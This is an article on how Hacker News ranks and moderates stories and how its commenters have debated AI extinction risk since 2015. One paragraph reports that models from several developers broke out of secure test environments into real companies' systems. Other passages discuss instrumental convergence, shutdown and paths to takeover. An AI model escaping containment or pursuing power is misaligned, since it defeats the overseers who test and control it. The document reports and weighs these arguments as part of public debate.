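# Hacker News and tech-industry opinion on AI risk

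## How Hacker News works, who runs it and who reads it

Hacker News is a website where programmers and startup founders share links and argue about them. Anyone can read it, and people with a free account can submit links, comment on them and vote for the ones they like. The site belongs to Y Combinator, an investor that buys small stakes in very young companies. The front page lists about thirty stories, in the same order for every reader.

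Hacker News users argue about AI's ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and bad code, and about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills off humanity or permanently takes control away from it. It's unclear whether these arguments change what developers and founders think about AI risk or only display opinions they formed elsewhere. If the arguments change opinions, whoever decides what reaches the front page has some power over how the industry thinks about the subject. If they only display opinions, a thread is an informal and possibly poor opinion poll, with results that depend on who posts.

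### From the new page to the front page

When a user submits an essay arguing that advanced AI could end in human extinction, the link first appears on the "new" page, which lists every submission. Daniel Gackle, the site's longest-serving moderator, who posts as dang, put the flow in 2022 at about 1,300 submissions a day. Dan Moore told RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, that few people look at that page and that four or five points make a difference. The first filter is therefore a handful of people who enjoy sifting through unsorted links, and it is unreliable. A project called Yayagram went through nearly a dozen submissions, by one user's count, before it caught on in 2021 and reached first place. The absence of an AI-risk essay from the front page on a given day is therefore very weak evidence that readers don't care about AI risk.

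Once the essay has some votes, the ranking formula takes over. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points}}{(\text{time since submission})^{g}}$$

where *g* is an exponent that users call gravity. The FAQ gives no value for it, but in the version of the code that the site's founder, Paul Graham, released to the public it was 1.8. At that value a story needs about 3.5 times the points of a story half its age to hold the same rank (2 to the power 1.8 is roughly 3.5), so early votes count for far more than late ones. The sorting was also a bit lumpy, at least in 2013. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), the software re-ranked a story when somebody voted for it and otherwise picked one of the top fifty at random every thirty seconds, which could leave a story in the wrong place for many minutes.

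A story's points do not measure agreement with it. The FAQ asks people to vote for what they find intellectually interesting, and a reader can upvote an essay on extinction because it's well argued or because the thread under it looks fun. Readers can't downvote stories, but they can ignore or flag an essay they think is nonsense.

Flagging is the stronger of the two tools. A user needs only about 30 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes on their posts) before the flag link appears. Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, gave the threshold as 30 in *An Update on Hacker News* (2014). In 2016, dang explained that flags push a story down the ranking and that enough of them kill it, which means the software closes it to new comments and hides it from everyone who hasn't chosen to see dead posts. Users above the same threshold can "vouch" for a dead post to bring it back. Moderators cancel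 flags they think are unfair and take flagging privileges away from people who abuse them.

The guidelines reserve flags for spam and off-topic stories, but many programmers could sincerely consider speculation about extinction off-topic on a technology site. A fairly small number of them might push a story down the rankings even if more users had upvoted it, at least until a moderator stepped in. Separate software demotes overheated discussions. This plausibly affects arguments about human extinction more than arguments about databases, though the FAQ gives no figures by topic.

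Users need 501 karma to downvote comments, and they can never downvote direct replies to their own. The text of a downvoted comment fades. This gives established users a say over tone that newcomers lack. A researcher who joins to defend AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, can post and upvote on the first day but can't downvote comments for some time. In 2014 the software also briefly killed heavily downvoted comments. According to Altman, users objected that this was too harsh a punishment for unpopular opinions, and the staff reversed it.

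Moderators influence which stories reach the front page. Since late 2014, they and a few reviewers have searched old submissions for good ones that got little attention, as Gackle (dang) explained in *Show HN: Second-Chance Pool* (2021). Software then places these at random on the lower part of the front page, where they rise or fall on votes. Gackle had earlier tried mixing in random new stories without human selection, and called the result a disaster. When a user asked how much of the front page came from the pool, he counted nine of the thirty stories at that moment and said the staff don't track the number. They also give most big media and big-company sites a lower weight by default.

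So the front page is partly edited, and a researcher can't treat a story's rank as a direct measure of what users want. According to the FAQ, nobody can derive rank from votes and time alone. Hacker News also has no personal feeds, so a story near the top reaches people who would never have looked for it. That is probably the best reason to think the site could change minds at all.

### Who has run it

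Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, launched the site as Startup News in February 2007, partly to try out Arc, a programming language he was designing. He renamed it Hacker News that August and stopped running it in March 2014. In *Meet the People Taking over Hacker News* (2014), Graham put Gackle in charge of the community and said Gackle had been doing most of the moderating for eighteen months. Scott Bell worked alongside Gackle until 2019.

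In April 2025 Tom Howard became the second public moderator. He had already been moderating unannounced for years, according to dang in *Tell HN: Announcing tomhow as a public moderator*. Gackle and Howard, who edit the front page, were both founders in the winter 2009 programme of Y Combinator, which owns the site.

### Readers, voters and commenters

Most of what is known about the audience comes from Gackle's remarks in comment threads. The site has no statistics page, and the staff deliberately limit how much they track people. They can count accounts and unique IP addresses, "and that's about it", Gackle wrote in 2020. Counting addresses can overstate the number of readers when one person uses a phone and a laptop, or understate it when people in an office share an address.

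A few figures come from outside Hacker News. Boing Boing's *Hacker News, "a community for Ex-Redditors"* repeated a 2013 figure from the news site TechCrunch. Similarweb (2026), which estimates web traffic, ranked Hacker News 4,435th among the world's websites in April 2026 but published no visitor total in that listing. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about Hacker News in its annual survey.

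| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views a day | 1.6 million | 2013 | TechCrunch, via Boing Boing |
| Readers a month | about 5 million | 2020 | dang |
| Unique visitors a month | about 5 million | 2022 | dang |
| Page views a day | perhaps 10 million, including a guess at automated traffic | 2022 | dang |
| Comments a day | about 13,000 | 2022 | dang |
| Share in the United States | 32–56% | 2018 | dang |
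| Share in Silicon Valley (part of the US share) | 5–14% | 2018 | dang |
| Share in Europe | 28–35% | 2018 | dang |
| Share in India | 2–7% | 2018 | dang |
| Average visit | 3.44 pages, 3 min 42 s | April 2026 | Similarweb |
| Surveyed developers who want to use it next year | 14.2% | 2025 | Stack Overflow |

The newest of these visitor counts dates from 2022, so it predates nearly all of the boom that followed ChatGPT. The country figures are older, and they are wide ranges because they depend on how one defines a user and a location.

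Bloggers whose posts reached the front page have published their own visitor logs, and their figures fall within Gackle's range but don't narrow it. One blogger, replying to KellyCriterion in *Ask HN: What is the international distribution/statistics of HN visitors?* in December 2025, reported that 51% of visitors from Hacker News were American. Schmalbach found about 36% in *Analyzing a Year of Hacker News Traffic*. Many readers block the software that produces such logs. Schmalbach's most popular post drew 9,700 visitors, who stayed for fifteen seconds on average. The true average is probably higher, because analytics programs often record zero seconds for a person who reads one page and leaves, but the figure is still a reason not to equate a visit with a careful read.

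Only about a tenth of the Hacker News community lives in Silicon Valley, dang wrote in 2020, complaining that readers mistake an ordinary comment from another country for an extreme one from their own. By that figure, outsiders are wrong to treat the site as the voice of Silicon Valley, as they often do. The evidence on occupations is thinner. *Who posts on Hacker News?*, an informal look at prolific contributors, found the head of a security company in Chicago, the head of an encrypted-backup company in Canada and a fair number of Europeans, but this is only suggestive.

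The Stack Overflow survey is more useful because it at least surveys developers. Among respondents who had used Hacker News considerably or consistently in the past year, 63.3% wanted to keep using it. They are included in the 14.2% of all respondents who wanted to use it in the coming year. Dividing 14.2 by 63.3 shows that at most about 22% of respondents had been regular users, and the real share is lower if any of the 14.2% were newcomers. So roughly four in five or more of the developers surveyed were not regular users, and any influence the site has on them must be second-hand. Stack Overflow's respondents are also self-selected, and a survey on a rival site for programmers could overcount or undercount Hacker News users.

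The gap between reading and writing is even larger. Users write about 13,000 comments a day, or 390,000 a month. Even if each comment came from a different person, commenters would make up at most 8% of the 5 million monthly visitors, and the true share must be well below that because regulars comment often. The 5 million is a count of addresses, which may represent fewer people, so the ceiling could be somewhat higher. Logged-in users, who do all the voting and commenting, also seem to be more American and more Californian than the audience as a whole. In dang's 2018 figures, including logged-out users brought Silicon Valley's share below 10% and the United States' share below 45%, towards the lower part of each range.

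Outsiders cannot tell how many people vote or whether voters resemble commenters. None of these sources breaks down readers, voters or commenters by their views on AI. A thread full of scoffing at extinction risk is therefore good evidence about its commenters, but little evidence about the millions who may have seen it without commenting.

### Y Combinator's interests

Y Combinator had invested in more than 5,600 companies by 2026, among them Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Y Combinator's tie to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is closer than an ordinary investment. Altman was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. OpenAI began in December 2015 as the first project of YC Research, the firm's nonprofit research arm, months after Altman published an essay on the dangers of machine intelligence.

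The size of Y Combinator's present stake in OpenAI is not public. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) put it at about 0.6%, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. His only source was an unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, so the figure deserves some caution. The existence of a stake is much better established. The AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out in December 2023 that Altman, who professed to own no equity in OpenAI, held some indirectly through Y Combinator.

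Y Combinator has also taken sides on AI law. In June 2024 it organised a letter against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Founders of more than a hundred startups signed it, and their objections included liability for what other people do with a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The letter shows the firm's position on regulation, but not what its partners believe about extinction, since someone can oppose a particular bill and still think the risk is real.

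For most of the site's life, users have accused it of favouring its owner's companies. Graham told TechCrunch in 2013 that such complaints were common and that there was no such bias. The Hacker News FAQ lists some privileges for Y Combinator's companies: job advertisements on the front page, front-page placement for startup launches, and founders' names shown in orange to other alumni. The staff otherwise describe themselves as editorially independent, and they follow a rule of moderating "less, not more" when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic. They say they followed this rule with Gruber's post about the OpenAI stake, leaving it alone when they would normally have pushed such a story down the page.

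That rule is a decent answer to the charge that the site buries criticism, but a weaker one to the charge that it promotes friends, since light moderation of every story about a Y Combinator company also spares the flattering ones. Anyone can record a story's points, age and rank and notice that it sits lower than the formula predicts, but only the staff can see whether flags, the software or a moderator caused it. The guidelines also ask users to email suspicions of manipulation to the moderators instead of posting them in threads.

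It isn't obvious which views on AI risk a self-interested owner would favor. A firm with billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI might gain from stories that make AI look immensely powerful, including some frightening ones, and lose from stories that persuade people to regulate it.

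## How much Hacker News discusses AI, and in what tone

About a quarter of the titles submitted to Hacker News now contain an AI term. In a count on mahl.me covering the same two weeks of May each year, AI terms appeared in 3.3% of titles in 2016, 5.8% in 2018, 3.5% in 2022, 15.2% in 2023 and 24.8% in 2026. The total number of submissions rose little over that time, so AI has mostly displaced other subjects.

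Interest in AI was lower in 2022 than in 2018. The share then more than quadrupled between May 2022 and May 2023, a period that included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It has grown much more slowly since then, by about 63% over three years.

Other counts give lower figures for 2026, mainly because they search for different words. HN Stats' *Days Since AI*, an unofficial live counter, has two settings. The strict one counts only titles with the standalone word "AI", which includes "AI-powered" but not "OpenAI", so it misses titles that mention only ChatGPT or Claude. The extended one adds "artificial intelligence", "LLM" (large language model, the technology behind chatbots), "GPT" and a list of model and company names. The counter's maker, who posts as beekthos, reported the results in *Show HN: How much of Hacker News is AI?* in August 2026. The strict setting matched 14.4%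 of the year's titles, up from 10.9% in 2025, and the extended one matched 21.9%, up from 16.1%. The extended figure is fairly close to mahl.me's 24.8%. The remaining gap could come from the word lists or from comparing two weeks in May with most of a year.

The choice of search terms affects the growth rate even more. On the strict setting, AI's share rose twentyfold, from 0.8% in January 2022 to 15.9% in February 2026, while mahl.me's count shows a sevenfold rise between May 2022 and May 2026. Part of the difference is probably a change in vocabulary, since people used to write "machine learning" or "neural network" where they would now write "AI". "AI" by itself didn't reach 1% of titles in any month until October 2016, but mahl.me's longer list of terms already matched 3.3% in May 2016.

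The vocabulary is still changing. *Every AI word of 2026, month by month* (Keser, 2026) counts 19 engineering terms in Hacker News stories and comments. Mentions of "personal agents", AI assistants such as OpenClaw that carry out tasks for their owner, fell from 2,963 in February 2026 to 450 in October. Keser writes that pretty much every 2026 word had peaked by April, which is a bit too strong, because six of the sixteen terms that peaked in 2026 did so in June or later. Even so, a word list fixed in January would have missed a fair amount by the autumn. Keser chose terms that engineers use at work, so the list doesn't measure how often people discuss AI safety or extinction. The other counts don't either, because they group product launches with warnings about human extinction.

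Some of the growth comes from people presenting their own projects under the "Show HN" label. These posts rose from about 805 a month in late 2022 to 4,199 in 2026, or from 3.2% to 13.4% of all submissions. By beekthos's extended count, about 24% of them were about AI throughout that period. Show HN posts about AI therefore make up roughly 3% of all submissions, or about a seventh of the 21.9% that have AI titles. Most of the rest are ordinary links.

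### AI on the front page

Most visitors never see most of these submissions, and AI makes up a larger share of the ones they do see. In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf sampled the top five stories for each day of February 2026. AI took four of the five places on 4 and 12 February, and arguably all five on 5 February, counting a story that lcamtuf considered covert marketing for an AI vendor. Only three days had no news about language models in the top five, and on each of those an AI story ranked sixth, seventh or eighth.

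If AI stories had reached the top five only in proportion to their 21.9% share of submissions, about eight days of the month should have had none (0.781 to the power 5, times 28). Only three days had none, which is closer to what a share of about 36% would produce. This rough calculation suggests that voters lift AI stories above their share of submissions, but it treats stories as independent of one another, and lcamtuf identified AI stories by reading them, which catches some that a word list would miss. By the strict count, February was also the peak month for AI among new submissions, though AI may have peaked on the front page in a different month. Flagging also affects samples like this, since a flagged story can fall out of the top five before anyone counts it.

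Zach Perkel, who heads applied AI at the software company Fractal, covered a much longer period in *When did AI take over Hacker News?* (2025). He collected 24,910 stories that had reached the top ten between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. According to FAUN.dev's short summary of the same title, he had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, label them. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) gives the quarterly counts of AI stories: 39 in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, 174 in the next quarter, and 337 in the third quarter of 2025, although the data covers only half of that quarter.

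That last number is hard to believe as Gizmodo presents it. Perkel's total works out at just over ten stories a day, or about 474 for the 46 days from 1 July to 15 August. If 337 of those were about AI, AI would have held 71% of the top ten, about twice the share lcamtuf's sample implies for the following February. The figure would make more sense as a projection for the whole quarter, which would put AI's share at about 36%, in line with lcamtuf's sample.

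FAUN.dev attributes the rapid growth in AI discussion to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, rather than to ChatGPT. The growth probably began before GPT-4's release, though GPT-4 may have sustained it. Perkel's count nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2023, which was mostly over when GPT-4 came out, and the word "AI" itself first appeared in more than 5% of new titles that February.

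### The tone of AI stories in 2025

People who say Hacker News has turned against AI usually cite Perkel's tone labels. In 2025, the share of top AI stories labeled negative rose from 27% in the first quarter to 36% in the second and 42% in the part of the third he covered, the highest since ChatGPT's release. Over the whole period since 2019, 52% of AI stories were positive.

Each quarter has a few hundred AI stories, so the last increase, from 36% to 42%, could easily be chance. The fifteen-point rise from the first quarter to the third is less likely to be chance, but it covers less than eight months, and a few news events could have driven it.

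No published series seems to extend Perkel's labels past August 2025. FeedBagel's *Tracking AI Coding Model Popularity via Hacker News Comments* describes the closest one, which records how commenters on each day's 200 most popular posts feel about particular coding models. A programmer who grows frustrated with one model and praises its competitor would change those scores even if their opinion of AI stayed the same.

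### The "AI doom" score

The main evidence on tone in 2026 comes from *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), a 2 April post presenting an April Fools' website that lets readers hide gloomy AI posts or see only those. The project was partly a joke and partly a test of easygenes's hunch that Hacker News had become overbearingly negative about AI. An AI model scored every top post and its top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism", making more than 300,000 separate judgments. According to easygenes, the score had doubled every year since ChatGPT came out and reached an all-time high in the weeks before the post.

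The description mentions no adjustment for the number of AI stories, and this matters a great deal. If posts on other subjects score about zero, the site-wide total is

$$T = N \times s \times d$$

where *N* is the number of posts, *s* is the share that concern AI and *d* is the average pessimism of an AI post. Suppose that there are 1,000 posts and each AI post scores 2. At the 2022 share of 3.5%, 35 AI posts produce a total of 70. At the 2026 share of 24.8%, 248 AI posts produce 496. The total has risen about sevenfold although no AI post is any gloomier than before. Averaging over all posts on the site wouldn't help, because the average rises by the same factor.

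Doubling every year from November 2022 to April 2026 would be roughly a tenfold increase, and the growth in AI stories could account for most of it. On the strict HN Stats figures, AI's share rose twentyfold. That could more than account for the increase, in which case the average AI post would have become more cheerful.

The timing counts against such a simple explanation, though. Much of the growth in AI's share came within months of ChatGPT's release, and mahl.me's figure rose only 1.6 times from May 2023 to May 2026. If the score did double each year, it rose eightfold over the same three years, so AI posts probably did get gloomier, unless AI's share of top posts grew far faster than its share of submissions. Perkel's 2025 figures also suggest that the tone soured. Dividing each month's score by the number of AI posts that month would mostly settle the question. Without that step, the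 project is weak evidence that the typical AI discussion became more pessimistic, and somewhat better evidence that a regular reader saw more pessimism about AI in total.

### Why these scores need a baseline

A negative share of 42% is lower than the figure for Hacker News as a whole. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach ran 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments on all subjects through DistilBERT, a small language model that sorts text by tone. Nearly 65% came out negative. Dubach suspected that the classifier might lean negative and tried five other models. The proportions varied, but all of them skewed negative.

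*350M Tokens Don't Lie*, from Outerbounds, a company that makes tools for data scientists, reached the opposite result. The company used Meta's Llama 3 70B model to rate about 100,000 comment threads, and the scores were mostly positive.

| Project | Texts | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkel | Top-ten stories about AI, January 2019 to August 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 52% positive overall, 42% negative in the last quarter |
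| Dubach | Posts and comments on all subjects | DistilBERT, compared with five other models | Nearly 65% negative |
| Outerbounds | Comment threads on all subjects, January 2020 to June 2023 | Llama 3 70B | Mostly positive |
| easygenes | Top posts and their top comments since 2010 | An AI model | Pessimism about AI doubling yearly |

Perkel's 42% can't be validly compared with Dubach's 65% or with the Outerbounds scores, because the projects used different texts and their models had different thresholds for negative. The first comparison would suggest that Hacker News is kinder to AI than to most topics, and the second that it is harsher. Llama never gave a thread the middle score of 5, so it must have scored neutral discussions as either positive or negative. It also gave a score of 1 to a thread that Outerbounds found mostly supportive.

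Perkel's sample of top-ten stories is also probably more negative than the site as a whole, because Dubach found that negative posts averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for all posts. It's unclear whether negativity attracts votes or controversial subjects attract both, but the sample would be skewed either way.

Perkel's reported shares for AI stories are not compared with those for other subjects. A fair comparison would use one classifier on AI stories and other stories of similar rank from the same quarter. If the negative share of stories about databases and space travel also rose by fifteen points in 2025, the rise Perkel found would reflect a worse mood across the site rather than anything particular to AI. This is a realistic possibility, since Outerbounds found a clear but modest decline in tone across all subjects between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly before the AI boom.

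### The moderator's explanation

Gackle thinks readers overestimate the site's hostility. Writing as dang in June 2026, he argued that people notice comments they dislike more often than comments they agree with, and that the disliked ones leave a stronger impression. AI enthusiasts and AI critics can therefore read the same threads and each remember a site full of the other side. He believes the effect is worse on Hacker News than on Reddit or Twitter because Hacker News doesn't sort users into separate communities, so they keep running into people they disagree with. He described one user who tried to prove how vile Hacker News was by linking to a nasty reply that had actually come from Twitter.

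The user Gackle was answering, johnfn, accepted much of this but thought the anti-AI comments were different in kind. johnfn was a devoted fan of the programming language TypeScript and had put up with plenty of criticism of it, but nobody had called people bad engineers for liking it. Critics of AI did say things like that, and called work made with AI embarrassing. Gackle replied that more people feel strongly about AI than about TypeScript, which would account for the difference.

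Gackle's argument is a good reason to distrust impressions, including the hunch that led easygenes to build the doom score, but it doesn't explain Perkel's numbers. The language model that labeled the 24,910 stories may well be biased, but its bias wouldn't grow between January and August. Gackle offered no counts of his own, and he has some reason to see the site's discussions favorably because he is in charge of them. Perkel's data do support Gackle's narrower claim that users are divided and not uniformly hostile, since fewer than half of the top AI stories were negative even in the worst quarter.

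### Dislike of AI and fear of extinction

None of these scores measures belief in extinction risk. Dubach's negative category includes criticism of technology, doubts about announcements, complaints about industry practices and frustration with programming interfaces. An AI story could fall into this category because its author thinks the products are overhyped, fears for programmers' jobs, is sick of low-quality machine-written text, resents a price rise or expects AI to kill everyone. The doom score from easygenes measures disgruntlement, although people who work on AI safety usually use "doom" to mean extinction or something close to it.

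It is unclear whether a negative tone should indicate more or less concern about AI risk. A commenter who considers language models a useless fad will write negative comments and probably puts the chance of extinction near zero. Another may be delighted with a new coding model and, for the same reason, worried about what its successors could do. Outerbounds had a related problem with threads about international students, which scored as very negative although the commenters sympathised with the students. A friendly, respectful thread about AI safety research might well score low too because the subject is grim.

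So the rise from 27% to 42% doesn't show whether belief in extinction risk rose, fell or stayed the same. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of comments from each year and record what the writers say about extinction, and none of these projects did that.

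## What commenters have argued about extinction risk since 2015

Hacker News only partly fits its reputation for scoffing at extinction risk. Plenty of commenters call the idea science fiction or a sales pitch, but in the threads since 2024 other users answer many of them, often at greater length. Two attempts to reassure readers, posted in November 2025 and June 2026, met a lot of resistance.

These threads can't substitute for a poll, because commenters choose which discussions to join and a few join many of them. The user ACCount37 wrote six comments defending the possibility of superhuman AI in one June 2026 thread, and had argued much the same in October 2025. Another user, pixl97, took the worried side in three threads over eight months. Without these two users' comments, the site would look noticeably more sceptical.

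Votes and flags also affect which comments readers see. In a June 2026 thread on Hacker News, a user complained that a comment with a positive score had suddenly been flagged, and dang replied that users had flagged it and the staff could only guess why. A thread from 2016 may share few commenters with one from 2026, so a change in the arguments doesn't mean anyone changed their mind.

### From Altman's essay to Cegłowski's talk

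In February 2015 Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He didn't expect the claim to be well received. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* he complained that many people are "almost proud" of their certainty that no machine will ever do what their brains do. His *Technology predictions* lists famously wrong forecasts and ends with a view he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015, that such machines are "prima facie ridiculous". Altman doesn't mention Hacker News in these pieces, so they are at most evidence about the technology people he knew.

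Some users were worried before Altman published. On 30 January 2015 davidrusu, in a comment collected by *HackerNews Readings*, called the problem very hard and pointed people to MIRI, a research institute that works on it. The same comment recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people could escape their control. In July 2017 another user called the book a must, according to *HN Books*. Because both sites collect book recommendations, they leave out anyone who thought the book was nonsense. These comments therefore show that some users were worried, but can't be used to estimate how many.

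OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015 drew 1,107 points and 376 comments, according to Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule*, an archive of old front pages. A second story that day, about Elon Musk and Y Combinator's plan to stop computers from taking over, drew 344 points and 171 comments. Interest was high, but a new lab with famous backers would have attracted people who had no view on extinction.

Users keep returning to one sceptical talk, which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Cegłowski opens with physicists in 1945 who wondered whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire, which he considers a legitimate worry. He then lays out the case for dangerous superintelligence and attacks it. Some of his arguments address the case itself. He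 says that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting a cat into a carrier, that Australia failed to get rid of its emus, and that a genius alone on an island wouldn't achieve much. His other arguments are about the believers, whom he compares to members of a religion. Boing Boing (2016) summed up his target as a fuzzy, evidence-free idea that had colonised brilliant people.

The talk drew 580 comments that December and 248 when somebody reposted it in November 2018. A January 2023 repost, weeks after ChatGPT came out, drew one. That was probably due more to luck on the new page than to a lack of interest in AI.

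### The threads since the 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

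Hacker News users now quote the statement to each other. In 2024 a commenter posted it in full to explain why AI safety matters. In October 2025 BeetleB wrote that they had never heard anyone worry about AI taking over humanity, and reducesuffering replied with the statement and a list of signatories. BeetleB answered that they had meant people they knew personally, and doubted that Altman was really worried. reducesuffering then quoted Altman's 2015 essay.

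The 2024 exchange took place under evilcat1337's *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, a story about Bostrom's book that got 47 points. One user recalled raving about the book in 2014 to people who couldn't see the appeal. Another asked what "safe" AI means, and hiAndrewQuinn explained instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Most people find money useful whatever they want from life, and an AI probably would too, but people eventually have enough and stop.

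BeetleB's exchange was in a Hacker News thread about an essay by the blogger dynomight. The thread had 32 points an hour after it was posted. In the essay, dynomight asks readers to imagine that thirty aliens with an IQ of 300 are about to land, then points out that AI of that ability might arrive within decades. nemomarx argued that thirty aliens who breed at human speed and bring no better technology don't look like the end of civilisation. ACCount37 replied that within ten years the aliens would be running Dell and beating everyone else at chip design.

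A month later Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, published a rebuttal of the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He thinks people should concentrate on raising these "mind children" well. The essay had 89 points after ten hours on Hacker News, and several commenters said it had made them feel worse. A commenter called delichon asked why people should expect better luck with machines if they can't reliably raise grateful human children.

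On 1 June 2026 thoughtpeddler (2026) reposted Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence*. Some users still admired it, and one said they often refer people to it. But holmesworcester rebutted eight of its arguments. emtel called the cat argument hilariously bad, because owners do get their cats into carriers, and zookeepers can get a tiger into one by drugging its food. Even critics tended to agree that Cegłowski had presented the other side fairly.

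### Text prediction and long tasks

Commenters have argued that a language model only predicts which words come next, so talk of it outwitting humanity is confused. They called AI a "fancy guessing algorithm" in October 2025, a magic 8-ball in November 2025 and "fancy probability machines" in June 2026.

In the October thread qsort gave what is probably the best reply, which is that people are mixing up two questions. If *A* is the arrival of AI above some level of ability, then

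$$P(\text{catastrophe from } A) = P(A) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid A)$$

How today's models work affects the probability of *A*, but has little bearing on the probability of catastrophe if *A* happens, which is what dynomight was writing about. To use made-up numbers, someone who gives *A* a 20% chance over thirty years, and catastrophe a 10% chance if *A* happens, arrives at a 2% chance of both. A person can therefore be quite sceptical about AI progress and still have reason to worry.

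The objection also implies that text predictors will remain bad at long, difficult work, and that forecast has held up poorly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. These are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. Still, "it only predicts text" describes how the systems work but is now a poor guide to what they can do. METR's figures don't show whether a model would ever pursue goals of its own.

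A more careful version of the objection is that models trained on human writing can't get far beyond human ability. tim333 answered by pointing to two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games, but its successor MuZero learned several games purely by playing itself and became better at them than any person. This is a decent argument against a hard limit, though most of life, unlike a game, has no clear winner to learn from.

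### From software to catastrophe

Other sceptics grant that AI may become very clever but ask how it would hurt anyone. XorNot wrote that a program in a data centre has few ways to act on the world, and that technicians still wire up the impressive robots by hand. charcircuit wrote that people can terminate a program. robertlagrant looked for concrete scenarios and found only ones in which the AI already has godlike powers.

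ben_w replied that the demand for a specific path is partly misplaced. Playing chess against Garry Kasparov, ben_w couldn't predict a single move and would still expect to lose. As for godlike powers, people already flatten mountains, transplant hearts and build bombs that work the way the sun does, all of which would have looked divine to our ancestors. I.e. a lot of "magic" is just engineering that the observer hasn't worked out yet.

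pixl97 argued that switching AI off may wreck the economy, because companies and armies are already building it into systems that are costly to shut down. There is also some evidence for the first step of a path to extinction. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in September 2026 that models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. Breaking into a company is far from killing everyone, but it weakens the view that an AI program stays contained and acts only when someone asks it a question.

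AlexandrB raised a stronger objection in the October thread, arguing that AI depends on chip factories, power stations and undersea cables, and that a world war would destroy it within months. An AI would therefore need people to survive, at least until machines could run that infrastructure themselves. This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future, but it's weaker against a slower process in which people hand over the factories because machines run them better.

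Commenters also dispute whether an AI would want to harm anyone. lukeschlather, defending Goertzel, thought a developer would have to deliberately train an AI to lie, hoard power and hide things. mitthrowaway2 answered that a shepherd doesn't need an inborn urge to kill wolves, only a wish to keep sheep. This reply is sound if an AI pursues its goal as single-mindedly as a shepherd guards a flock, but commenters disagree about whether today's training produces such an AI.

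Several of these exchanges are mainly about the burden of proof. Using Cegłowski's own opening example, smaudet argued that the physicists of 1945 could stop worrying about igniting the atmosphere because they had calculations, and that nobody has equivalent calculations for AI.

### Who controls the machines

Many users fear whoever owns the AI more than the AI itself. jhanschoo wrote in 2024 that humanity as a whole is already far more powerful than any individual, and that we cope by not trusting any one group with all the decisions. In the same thread, zxcb1 credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with seeing corporations as the first artificial intelligences, "machines of flesh and blood". In June 2026, blamestross feared that companies, governments and religions would absorb AI and become even more dominant.

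ACCount37 answered that institutions scale badly. Each person added to a company brings more meetings and more private interests, whereas a developer can copy an AI as many times as the hardware allows, and the copies might share one purpose. A second user objected that AI systems have communication limits too. They do, but those limits would have to be very tight for AI systems to scale as badly as a large corporation.

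When OpenAI was founded, Musk and Altman argued that many AIs controlled by many people would hold back the occasional villain. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that both sides kept asking who would "use" an intelligence a billion times more powerful than humanity, "as if it were a microwave". It argued that who owns such an AI hardly matters if nobody can control it.

Runaway AI and the people who own AI could both be dangerous, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. In 2024, krisoft argued that a developer might succeed in making an AI loyal, but it would then be loyal to the developer. In a July 2025 Hacker News thread (47 points) about AI researcher Gary Marcus's rising estimate of the chance of doom, OgsyedIE described a few hundred owners using AI to squeeze out everyone else through a series of sensible business decisions. So a commenter who says billionaires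 are the real problem may be as pessimistic as anyone who believes in runaway AI.

### Fear as marketing

In April 2026 rolph posted *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, a BBC article that reached 168 points in an hour. An early comment said people should have learned the lesson from GPT-2, the 2019 language model that OpenAI had called too dangerous to release. In June AbuAssar (2026) posted *GPT-2*, an article on that episode. In response, minimaxir was more forgiving, arguing that caution made sense in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine text would do, but that similar talk about Anthropic's Mythos model was a marketing gimmick.

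Some users think companies talk up the danger to persuade legislators to pass rules that open-source competitors can't afford to follow. There is some evidence for this view. The 2023 statement came shortly after Altman suggested to Congress that the government license risky models, as Pirate Wires (2023) noted.

If frightening people were simply good for business, though, all the big developers should do it. No Meta executives signed the 2023 statement, and Meta went on building and promoting its own models. This is only moderately strong evidence against the marketing explanation, because companies can have different marketing strategies. Altman's essay is slightly stronger evidence, because he published it months before OpenAI existed.

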